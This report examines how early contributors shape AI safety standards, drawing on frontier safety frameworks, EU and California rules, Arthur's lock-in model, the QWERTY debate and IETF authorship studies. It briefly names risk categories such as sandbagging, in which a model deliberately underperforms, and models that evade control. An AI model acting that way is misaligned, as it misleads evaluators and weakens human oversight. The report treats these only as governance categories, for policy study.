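# How early technical contributors shape long-lived AI safety standards

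## The question and the terms it uses

Technical standards are shared specifications, such as the gauge of a railway track or the steps of a safety test, that many organisations follow so that their products work together and buyers and regulators have something to check them against. Committees write most formal standards, usually starting from a first draft that someone brings. That draft already contains choices about what to cover, how to measure it and what to call it. Economists and historians of technology have long asked how far such choices outlast the people who made them, and whether those people profit. The question is recent in AI safety because the first lists of dangers to test for are only a few years old.

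One case shows why people ask how early technical contributors shape long-lived AI safety standards. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed four dangers the company would test its models for: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice issued in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, also lists four: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. *California Senate Bill 53*, which followed in September, defines "catastrophic risk" to cover expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting without human supervision; and models that evade control.

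The European text clearly resembles OpenAI's framework, but the reason is uncertain. OpenAI was early and in contact with lawmakers. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI presented the same four areas to the US Senate while the company was still drafting its framework. But OpenAI also credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, so a common source could explain the overlap. The European wording also differs from OpenAI's.

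OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as an account of how the company's practices fit the new laws. The framework uses the European code's four names and repeats its definition of cyber offence almost word for word. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is close to California's. In this case, the company clearly borrowed from the law.

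An *early technical contributor* is a person or organisation that supplies the first draft, framework or test behind a standard. Such a contributor may or may not be influential, so showing influence requires separate evidence, such as copied wording or a record of who attended the drafting meetings.

### What counts as a standard

In this report, a *standard* is a published specification or rule that many organisations agree to follow, by choice or because a law refers to it. Some scholars prefer a narrower sense. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi use the official definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which requires a document to be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". They reject wider definitions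 because they cover too many kinds of document for a focused study. The wider sense works better for a question about first drafts, since industry consortia and government institutes now produce AI guidance and benchmarks that often serve the same purpose as formal standards.

The European code is a standard under the wider definition. OpenAI's 2023 document is a *frontier safety framework*, one company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A standard can be developed from such a framework.

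*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes documentary standards, which give an approved way to carry out a process, from measurement standards, which fix a quantity such as the kilogram. AI safety evaluation needs elements of both, a procedure for testing and a scale for the results, and an early contributor can shape either.

### From first draft to published standard

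A *standards body* is an organisation whose committees write and maintain standards, and a *working group* is the committee within it that writes a particular one. ISO/IEC (2026) publish detailed rules for developing a standard. The voters in this process are "participating members", the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part.

| Stage | Document | What moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
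| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A formal proposal within 24 months; otherwise the item lapses |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, plus a promise of experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
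| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | A 12-week vote: two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | A six-week vote with the same thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of errors only |

A company cannot submit a proposal in its own name, so it works through its national body or an organisation with liaison status. The proposer must make every effort to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline, and must nominate a project leader. The committee considers this nomination when it appoints the project leader, who then normally leads the working group's discussions of the project. ISO's proposal form has a box for an existing document to serve as the starting point, and a proposer can ask for an attached draft to enter the system as a working draft or even as a committee draft.

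The proposer therefore starts with a text and probably a friendly project leader. The rules also give the original scope some protection, because even if the working group agrees to expand it or to make significant technical changes to the document, the parent committee must confirm the decision by a two-thirds vote. Deadlines also discourage starting over. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, so a group that throws out its first draft has less time to finish.

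However, committees must respond to every comment they receive, and members can press their objections. A *consensus rule* requires broad agreement, so a determined minority can delay or block a change. ISO and IEC apply a fairly mild form. They define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, and they leave the committee's leadership to judge whether consensus exists. They also state that sustained opposition is not a veto. In the two formal votes, though, a draft is stopped if more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

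A committee can take a shorter route by adopting an outside organisation's document as a "Publicly Available Specification", a lighter kind of publication for urgent needs. Governments also bring drafts. The UK government intended its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as a basis for a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. For the European AI code, the European Commission instead appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and over nine months they went through several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and other experts.

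### How a voluntary document gains force

A published standard does not bind anyone by itself, and the most direct way for it to gain force is a reference in law. In the EU, two official standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act. A company that follows them gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators start by assuming it complies. The code of practice is less closely linked to the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, though the duties it covers are compulsory.

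California went further and made the industry's practice of writing safety frameworks mandatory, so this type of document spread along with the list of dangers. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily as a best practice, and then required every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with one. The law also requires these companies to describe how they build national and international standards into their frameworks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise compares the framework that the European code requires with the safety policies developers already had.

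When a few large buyers dominate a market, they can also get suppliers to follow a standard by requiring certification. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work well for AI, because developers sell general-purpose models into so many sectors that few customers have that much leverage. Trade rules add weaker pressure, since the World Trade Organization encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards but allows broad exceptions.

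Some standards come into common use without enforcement because people need compatibility. A railway company matches its neighbour's gauge so that trains can run on both networks. Safety standards lack this incentive, because a model works just as well if its developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported low uptake of international AI standards, with the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. Much of the best evidence on early contributors comes from the internet and telecoms, where anyone who leaves the standard loses compatibility, so it may overstate how firmly the first version of a standard would hold in AI safety.

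### How a category decides what gets measured

An *evaluation category* is a class into which a scheme sorts risks, hazards or levels of assurance before anyone tests for them. A *taxonomy* is the full set of categories with their definitions.

Persuasion is an example of what a category does. In 2023 OpenAI gave each of its four categories a scale from low to critical. A model would score medium on persuasion if its output was about as convincing as an ordinary op-ed, and high if it matched what the company called a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI committed to deploying only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, so a high persuasion score could have stopped a launch.

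OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The company chose to address it instead through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse, and no longer scored models' persuasiveness when deciding whether to release them. In 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back under the European term "harmful manipulation", giving it a heading but no risk tiers. It described its approach as exploratory and argued that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it.

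Companies often have practical reasons for how they draw up a first taxonomy. OpenAI said that separate categories would let it use specialist staff and fit safeguards to each domain, and it admitted that its groupings also reflected "operational efficiencies" and a wish to keep the list short. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive". These practical reasons are sensible for one company setting up a testing team, but a regulator might have started elsewhere, for instance with the harms the public most wants to prevent.

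The European code has a similar boundary. Its drafters recognised five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and gave examples such as privacy, the environment and concentration of power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the four specified risks are the only ones providers must always assess. Providers must consider the others when they draw up their own lists, but can conclude that none of them qualifies.

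### Three claims to test separately

The idea that whoever writes the first draft wins for good combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The persistence claim is that the categories, measures and vocabulary of a standard's first version are still in use many years later. It would fail if later editions dropped the original categories about as often as categories added later, or if users regularly left first standards for newer rivals. Survival alone does not show that being first was the cause, because a good choice would last too. *Path dependence* is a stronger claim, that the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. *Lock-in* is stronger still, and means that a known and feasible better alternative loses because switching costs too much or nobody can coordinate the switch. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its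 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 still dated from 2023. This is suggestive, but AI's record is still short, and under three years is not long for a standard to last.

The commercial claim is that firms earn more because they helped write a standard's first version. It would fail if these firms did no better than similar firms that stayed out, or if their lead predated the standard. The second possibility needs particular care, since rich companies can afford to send engineers to committees and would probably do well anyway. The clearest channel for profit is the *essential patent*, which anybody implementing the standard must infringe or license. ISO/IEC require proposers to disclose the patents they know of and to ask the holders to promise to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A list of dangers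 is unlikely to be patented, so if early contributors to AI safety standards gain commercially, they probably do so in another way, perhaps through rules that match tests they already run.

The revision claim is that later open processes, in which outsiders can comment or vote, seldom change what the first authors chose. Drafting records in which comments and ballots regularly altered categories or definitions would count against it. Revision differs from persistence, because a standard can fall out of use without its committee ever changing a word. OpenAI's 2025 update is weak evidence either way, because the company took outside advice but made the decision itself. The newer rules differ in how much revision they provide for. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter suggested a review every two years. California's law requires a yearly assessment of whether to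 update its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not its definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets out the dangers the law covers.

The same shortage of evidence affects all three claims. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposed or drafted particular standards, and no public datasets on who adopts them.

### Extension, redefinition and replacement

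Testing the revision claim requires counting revisions, which come in three kinds. *Extension* adds categories and leaves the existing ones unchanged, as when OpenAI added a research category in 2025 for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. *Redefinition* keeps a category but changes its meaning. The same OpenAI update narrowed the tracked CBRN category to biological and chemical capabilities and moved nuclear and radiological ones to the research list. *Replacement* abandons one scheme for another, as when the United States dropped the security classes of its Orange Book, a 1980s manual for rating computer systems, and adopted the international Common Criteria.

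Redefinition is the easiest to miss because the label often stays the same. In 2023, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity was to be able to produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the same level as the ability to find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems, and names Astra as the first model to meet it.

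Revisions tend to combine these kinds of change. The 2025 update added research categories, but it also cut four risk levels to two and split up "model autonomy", keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moving self-replication to the research list. Dropping a single category, as OpenAI did with persuasion, counts as redefinition because the scheme stays in place while its coverage changes. A long run of extensions supports the persistence claim, and a replacement counts against it. Redefinition counts partly for the claim and partly against it, because the first authors' vocabulary has lasted but their measures have not.

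## When an early choice becomes hard to undo

A standard's first version may last because it was good, or because so many people have adopted it that switching has become hard. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of the second case, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in a published article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

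### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies also have what Arthur called increasing returns, meaning that each is worth more to a new adopter if more people have already chosen it. This can happen because experience improves a popular technology or because users benefit from sharing a convention.

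Take an adopter whose own taste favours B. Let nA and nB be the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and let s be the gain from each earlier adopter. A is worth a + s·nA to this person and B is worth b + s·nB, where b is larger than a. The adopter chooses A, against their own taste, when

a + s·nA > b + s·nB, or equivalently nA − nB > (b − a) / s.

A's lead is nA − nB. Once it exceeds the extra value that people who prefer B get from having their preference, divided by the gain per earlier adopter, they choose A too. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

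If the own-taste advantage is 2 and the gain per earlier adopter is 0.1, the critical lead is 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters. When A leads by exactly 20, someone whose own taste favors B is indifferent between the two. At 21, A is worth slightly more to them.

How long this takes depends on the order of arrival. Until one side is 21 ahead, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk that ends at 21 or −21. Let T(x) be the average number of adoptions left before the market tips when the lead is x. The next adoption counts as one and moves the lead to x + 1 or x − 1, so T(x) = 1 + ½T(x + 1) + ½T(x − 1). Since T is zero at 21 and −21, the solution is T(x) = 441 − x². Starting from a lead of zero, the market tips after 441 adoptions on average, assuming that indifferent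 adopters follow their own taste.

In the same random walk, A's chance of winning with a lead of x adopters is (x + 21) / 42. A lead of one raises that chance only from 50% to 52%, while a lead of ten raises it to 74%. An early contributor therefore gains a real advantage by bringing a group of committed users, but very little by being one user ahead.

Arthur stressed that small early events can decide the result, so an observer who knows everyone's tastes still cannot predict the winner. If returns were constant or diminishing, these events would average out and the two technologies would split the market evenly. He also noted that modest subsidies stop working once one technology is far enough ahead. In the example, when A leads by 100, someone who prefers B gains 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 by choosing A, so a subsidy to B below 8 would not change their choice.

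Arthur called a market "locked in" once everyone chooses the same technology. The definition of lock-in for standards is stricter because it also requires a better alternative. In the example, A and B are equally good, so the outcome is arbitrary but harmless. Harm becomes possible when the two technologies improve at different rates, because early adopters may all choose the one that starts out better, even if the other would have become better with use.

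### The QWERTY keyboard and its critics

The most famous real example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and rearranged them to stop the metal typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. The layout's position was weak at first. David estimated that the United States had about 5,000 QWERTY machines in 1880, and makers of rival machines without typebars soon offered a layout that David considered more sensible.

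David thought that QWERTY became the standard because the pioneers of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines with the layout that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same one. Retraining a typist was expensive, while putting a different keyboard on a machine was becoming cheap, so rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it.

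David concluded that competition had led the industry to "the wrong system". He pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. They described flaws in the Navy study in a later article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their speed rose 75% after 83 hours. A group of 18 who received more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the testers compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and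 Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also cited a report that Dvorak, who was a naval officer at the time and owned the patent on the keyboard, had run the experiment himself.

A 1956 trial for the US government's General Services Administration gave the opposite result. Ten typists who trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day took well over 25 days to regain their old typing speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. The government decided within months to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). The trial was small, and it tested retraining people who could already type rather than teaching beginners. Still, the Navy's ten-day figure is too unreliable to show that QWERTY was the wrong choice.

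### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that other writers had tended to mix up:

- **First-degree path dependence:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life.
- **Second-degree path dependence:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
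- **Third-degree path dependence:** a better alternative is, or was, known and feasible, and people still fail to adopt it.

Only the third degree is lock-in as defined for standards. Liebowitz and Margolis counted the difficulty of getting everyone to switch as a cost like any other. If retraining every typist would cost more than the faster typing is worth, keeping the old keyboard is the right decision. Lock-in therefore exists only when switching would benefit users as a whole but costs too much for each of them to do alone.

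Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases were rare because anyone who knows of a better option can profit from bringing people over to it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B. Everyone then chooses A, although B would have given each user more once over thirty people were using it. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B could pay the first few people to choose it and recover the money later. Arthur had deliberately left such owners out of his model.

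They also cited video recorders, where the first format lost. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS, a rival format with a larger cassette and a longer recording time, was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. The owners of VHS could recruit partners and match their rival's prices because they expected to earn the money back.

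### Later work on the keyboard

Most later research has gone against David's interpretation. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, argued that QWERTY could only have been inefficient between the invention of Dvorak's keyboard and the arrival of the personal computer. Since then most people have composed their own text on screen, and thinking takes them longer than typing. In the same year Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a laboratory market cannot easily reproduce the years of investment in a skill that were central to David's argument.

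The economist Neil Kay seems to have changed his mind. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) ran simple probability tests and concluded that they strongly supported David and Arthur. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argued the reverse, citing Kay's count of how often letters on neighbouring typebars, the ones most likely to jam, appear together in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. In about 145,000 words, this happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They concluded that QWERTY was close to the best possible design for its machine.

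Galbraith and Kay also suggested that Sholes and his partner kept the design principle as a trade secret. The evidence for this is thinner, because the partners hardly mention keyboard design in their surviving letters.

The letter count is good evidence that QWERTY was no accident, but it does not explain why people still use the layout long after typebars disappeared. Arthur thought the most common pattern in practice was that people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. He gave Britain's narrow railway gauge and the programming language FORTRAN as examples. The same could happen to a list of AI dangers that suited the models of 2023.

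### From technologies to institutions

A safety standard is closer to a rule than to a product like a typewriter or video recorder. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) extended Arthur's argument to institutions, meaning both formal organisations and public policies. He used "path dependence" only for processes in which each step makes it harder to turn back.

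Pierson began with four sources of increasing returns that Arthur had identified:

- **Set-up costs:** after paying a large initial cost, people want to keep using what they have.
- **Learning:** people get better at using a system with practice.
- **Coordination:** a choice is worth more when others make the same one.
- **Expectations:** people choose what they think will win, which helps it to win.

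The economic historian Douglass North had already argued that all four apply to institutions. Pierson added that they are often stronger in politics than in markets. Laws bind people who dislike them, and those in power can change the rules to strengthen their own position. Mistakes are harder to correct because it is hard to tell which policy caused a bad result. Few rivals compete to replace a poor institution, politicians tend to focus on the short term, and political rules usually favour the status quo.

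This was also a reply to Liebowitz and Margolis. An entrepreneur can patent a better video recorder and raise money to promote it, but nobody can do that with a better constitution. Pierson agreed that second-degree cases are of little use to policymakers, who cannot avoid a mistake they cannot foresee. But he thought these cases still mattered for explaining why societies developed as they did.

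Pierson relies more on theory than on measurement. Some of his evidence is about survival, such as the sociologist Theda Skocpol's study of the largest American voluntary associations. In that study, 19 of the 40 founded before 1900 kept more than about 1% of the population as members for at least fifty years. This is consistent with increasing returns, but the groups may also have lasted because they served their members well.

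### What keeps a taxonomy in place

Taxonomies resemble the information codes that an organisation needs to function. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares such codes to long-lived equipment, which is expensive to install and tends to stay in use. At least four things could make a taxonomy of AI dangers more valuable the longer people use it.

One benefit of keeping a taxonomy unchanged is that new safety scores can be compared with earlier ones, which makes them more informative. After redefining a category, a developer can restore the comparison by retesting its old models if it has kept them, but this takes time and money. The benefit comes mainly from an organisation's own past use of the taxonomy, whereas in Arthur's model it comes from other people's adoption. Two companies could therefore keep different lists for years without either becoming the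 standard.

Trained staff are a weaker source of lock-in. A typist's skill depended on one keyboard layout, but a biologist who tests models for dangerous knowledge can do the same work if the standard puts it under a different heading.

Writing and checking the questions in a test suite takes experts a lot of work, while running the tests again takes little. This gives companies a reason to keep the categories they already test for. It is less of an obstacle to a new taxonomy, which can reuse many old tests under new names. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and companies can reconsider the categories when they replace the tests.

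References in law probably make an early choice hardest to undo, because companies can no longer drop it. OpenAI was able to drop persuasion from its own list of risk categories in 2025, but a company following the European code must always assess harmful manipulation. Companies that expect regulators to keep a list also have a reason to match it in their own documents. The law mostly fixes the names and scope of the categories, so the tests can still change.

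Compatibility was a major reason the keyboard layout persisted, but it is largely absent for AI safety taxonomies. In Arthur's model, this means each earlier adopter adds a smaller gain for later ones. If that gain were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a technology would need a lead of more than 200 adopters before everyone chose it, and reaching that lead would take 201² = 40,401 adoptions on average. There are far fewer AI developers than that, so a safety taxonomy is unlikely to become universal through voluntary adoption alone.

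### When persistence counts as lock-in

The keyboard dispute suggests a test. A first version that has lasted counts as locked in only if it meets four conditions:

1. There was a specific alternative, and the people who could have changed the standard knew about it.
2. Evidence from someone with no stake in the alternative shows that it was better. The Navy study fails on this point.
3. The total gain from switching would have exceeded the total cost, including retraining, new tests, lost comparability and the effort of getting everyone to move together.
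4. People kept the old version because moving alone was too costly or because they could not agree on a joint move, for instance because a minority blocked it in committee.

The third condition is the hardest to check, since few organisations publish what switching standards would cost them. An actual replacement elsewhere is useful evidence, because it shows that at least some users found the switch worthwhile.

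Path dependence requires less evidence. It could be enough, for example, to show that similar groups ended up with different standards after starting with different first versions. If that evidence is also missing, we can say only that the standard has persisted. QWERTY has persisted and is probably path dependent, but nobody has shown that it meets the second and third conditions.

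## How first drafts win adoption in an open committee

There is very little public data on how drafts win over AI standards committees. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has written many of the internet's technical standards since 1986, keeps far better records. Anyone can take part, and most of the discussion happens on public mailing lists. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mailing list archive held about 3 million messages from almost 1,400 lists in March 2026. A public database also records drafts with their authors, dates and revisions, although its older entries are patchy.

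### From draft to publication

Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. It lapses after six months unless its authors revise it or the IETF publishes it as a Request for Comments (RFC). The RFC series contains the IETF's standards and many other technical documents.

IETF drafts reach publication by two routes. An individual draft goes to an editor, who asks experts to review it. A working group draft belongs to a committee, whose chair decides when the members have reached consensus. Only working group drafts can become official standards. Individual drafts can become informational or experimental RFCs, and Simcoe (2008), in *Standard Setting Committees*, found that their review is much less contentious.

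About 50% of the IETF working group drafts first submitted between 1998 and 2004 became RFCs, compared with 9% of individual drafts. In 2025, the IETF still published only 208 RFCs, while participants submitted 3,274 drafts, according to its *IETF Snapshot 2025*.

A draft could succeed for at least three reasons:

- **Being early:** it arrives before its rivals, and people start building on it.
- **Being well known:** people read it because they recognise an author's name.
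- **Being better:** it solves the problem more effectively than the alternatives.

Good drafts, a strong reputation and early knowledge of what a committee needs are hard to separate as reasons for adoption, because a good engineer tends to have all three. Counting whose drafts succeed therefore reveals little about why they succeed. A better test would vary one factor while holding the other two constant.

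### The "et al" experiment

Between 1999 and 2004, clerks at the IETF accidentally ran a test of the effect of authors' names. They emailed an announcement of each new draft to the whole organisation and typed in the authors by hand. As submissions surged, they began to shorten long author lists to "et al", mostly in the rush before the IETF's three yearly meetings. The management researchers Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming recognised in *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (2008) that the clerks had hidden some well-known names more or less at random.

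Authors counted as well known if they had ever chaired a working group. The main comparison covered 296 individual drafts, each with two or three authors, one of whom was a current or former chair but not the first author. The announcement named the chair for 242 drafts and hid the chair's name for 54. The IETF published about 31 of the drafts with a named chair (13%) and 2 of those with a hidden one (4%). At the higher rate, about 7 of the 54 would have become RFCs.

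The size of the gap is surprising because every draft listed all its authors on the front page, which was usually one click away. Many readers apparently decided which drafts to open from the announcement alone.

Chairs' names were not hidden entirely at random. Drafts with a hidden chair had more authors on average (2.9 against 2.4) and arrived about a year and a half later than those with a named chair. Simcoe and colleagues also looked at 1,844 drafts that had no chair among their authors. Those announced with "et al" also had more authors and came later, but the IETF published 5% of them, against 6% of those with all names listed. Timing and author numbers therefore probably explain little of the publication gap between drafts with named and hidden chairs.

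Names seem to have helped drafts by attracting attention. A new draft received about four email replies on average. In the first three days, drafts with a named chair received about a third more replies than others, and two-thirds of that advantage disappeared when the announcement hid the name. The researchers suggested that authors who hear nothing may give up, while those who get early comments can improve their drafts. This resembles Arthur's model, in which small early events can decide the outcome. But the experiment changed the names and did not separately change the amount of discussion, so the replies are not enough to prove this explanation.

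Regular participants also seem to have recognised authors' employers from their names. Individual drafts whose authors came from more than one organisation were about 6 percentage points more likely to become RFCs. The announcements did not list employers, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared when an announcement used "et al" and named authors from only one organisation.

### How large and how general the effect is

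The estimate depends on which drafts the researchers include. The table shows their results for individual drafts, in percentage points.

| Analysis | Drafts | Gain from having a chair as author | Part of the gain lost when the name is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, two or three authors, all with a chair | 296 | Not estimated | 8 |
| 2008, two or three authors, with or without a chair | 2,140 | 7 | 4 |
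| 2008, widest sample | 3,087 | 7 | 2 (p = 0.11) |
| 2009, simplest model | 3,719 | 10 | 6.6 |

In the widest 2008 sample, hiding the name removed only about a third of the chair's advantage. If names had no effect, a result at least this large would turn up about one time in nine (p = 0.11), which is too often for the usual standard of evidence. The researchers thought a name further down a long list might matter less.

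A longer version of Simcoe and Waguespack's (2009) study, *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used drafts from 2000 to 2003 and found a clearer effect from hiding authors' names. When the researchers accounted for how many RFCs each author had already published, hiding an experienced author's name still reduced a draft's chances, but hiding a chair's name made almost no further difference. Readers seem to have responded more to an author's record of past success than to the title of chair.

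*Status, Quality, and Attention*, published in a journal in 2011, estimated that names could explain up to three-quarters of the publication gap. The direction of the result is the same in all three versions, but its size is uncertain.

All three versions found little or no effect among drafts that already belonged to working groups. This makes sense, because a committee that has commissioned a draft will read it whoever wrote it. But the evidence is limited, since the announcements hid a chair's name in only about 54 of Simcoe and Waguespack's 1,326 working group drafts. Their estimate was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. An effect as large as the one for individual drafts would be well within that range.

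The experiment shows that a name can help an individual draft become an RFC, but official standards come from working groups, and it does not show that names decide which drafts become standards. In the 296-draft comparison, working groups took up 2% of the drafts whose chair was hidden and 3% of those whose chair was named. They took up so few drafts that the data could not have revealed even a fairly large difference.

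### Whether well-known authors wrote better drafts

If clerks hid names at random, the drafts with and without the chair's name were about equally good, so quality cannot explain the gap between them. But readers may have had a good reason to look at names if experienced authors usually write better drafts.

Simcoe and colleagues tested whether the IETF let chairs publish weaker work by counting how often later RFCs, patents and academic articles cited 429 RFCs that had started as individual drafts. If it had, the chairs' RFCs should have drawn fewer citations than the others, but they found no significant difference in citations from any of the three sources. They concluded that readers used names as a guide to quality and did not hold chairs to a lower standard.

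This test compares average RFCs, but favouritism would show up mainly in the drafts that only just got through, so a few excellent documents by chairs could hide several weak ones. Citations may also reflect reputation. In the 2009 version, which covered 479 RFCs, chairs received more citations from other RFCs but not clearly more from patents, and the results for academic articles were inconclusive. Citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. The network engineer Christian Huitema examined a sample of documents for the RFC Editor's *RFC Evaluation 2018* (2021) and found that citation counts did not track real-world use well.

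The IETF's readers may have been sensible to use an author's reputation as a shortcut, but this still puts an unknown engineer with an equally good draft at a disadvantage, because fewer people will read it. The same could happen to a small research group proposing a taxonomy of AI dangers, at least until a committee adopts its proposal.

### Networks and employers

IETF participants have long worried about who has influence. The IETF's *IETF Problem Statement* includes the headings "Concentration of Influence in Too Few Hands" and "Excessive Reliance on Personal Relationships".

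In *The Web We Weave* (2022), computer scientists Khare, Karan and colleagues tried to measure that influence by mapping who replied to whom in about 2.1 million emails from 2000 to 2019. They scored each person by how often that person lay on the shortest path between two others in this network. Someone with a high score connects people who would otherwise have little contact.

The researchers then tried to predict which of 11,632 drafts working groups would adopt. The groups adopted 17%. The scores came from the five years before each draft, so a draft's own success could not have raised its authors' scores.

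AUC, the measure used to judge the predictions, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen adopted draft above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Draft authors' network scores alone reached 0.655, and the share of authors among the most influential participants reached 0.663. Combining all the information about authors and their communication gave 0.692, and adding the text of emails about the drafts raised this to 0.744. The number of drafts that authors had previously submitted predicted adoption no better than guessing.

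Influence predicts adoption only modestly. In a model that accounted for the other features, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the score of a draft's best-connected author was associated with about 18% higher odds of adoption. For an average draft, this would raise the chance of adoption from 17% to between 19% and 20%.

Drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper also had better chances of adoption, while those with an author from China Mobile did worse. Khare and colleagues concluded that influential authors and prominent employers increase the chance of adoption, but their data show only a correlation. A well-connected engineer at Cisco may get a draft adopted because colleagues trust the name, because the draft is good, or because Cisco can build and test the idea first.

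Mergers offer a better way to separate an employer's effect from the person's own, because the person stays the same while the employer changes. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term technical direction, described research on mergers in its report on a 2021 workshop. When a large organisation absorbed a small one, the small organisation's people became significantly more likely to chair working groups. This suggests that an employer's size helps in itself. But large companies may buy small ones whose engineers are already gaining influence, and chairing a group is different from getting a draft adopted.

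Influence in the IETF has spread across more people. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5% of participants would have cut the main connected network by more than half. By 2015–2019, it would have taken removing about 15%. Still, the top 10% sent almost 44% of all emails on average, and newcomers were taking longer to join that group.

The evidence on companies is less encouraging. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the ten most common employers accounted for 25.6% of RFC authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. Huawei and Google gained ground while Microsoft and Nokia declined. Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations*, traced 6,940 organisations between 2001 and 2023 and found that inequality between them was very roughly stable.

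These findings are compatible because a company can keep its influence by replacing engineers who leave, even if no single engineer is indispensable. An organisation that contributes early may therefore keep its influence longer than an individual who does.

### From publication to use

Committee approval does not guarantee that anyone will use a standard. McQuistin and colleagues studied 155 RFCs that experts had already labelled as successfully deployed or not. Most facts about RFC authors, such as their location or whether they worked in universities, did not predict success. The documents mattered more. Protocols did better if they added value to existing protocols or replaced an earlier RFC, and worse if they needed changes across the whole internet.

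A well-known author may therefore help a draft get published without helping it get used. However, the sample is small and includes only documents that passed review. By then, most weak drafts by unknown authors had dropped out, along with some good ones that nobody read.

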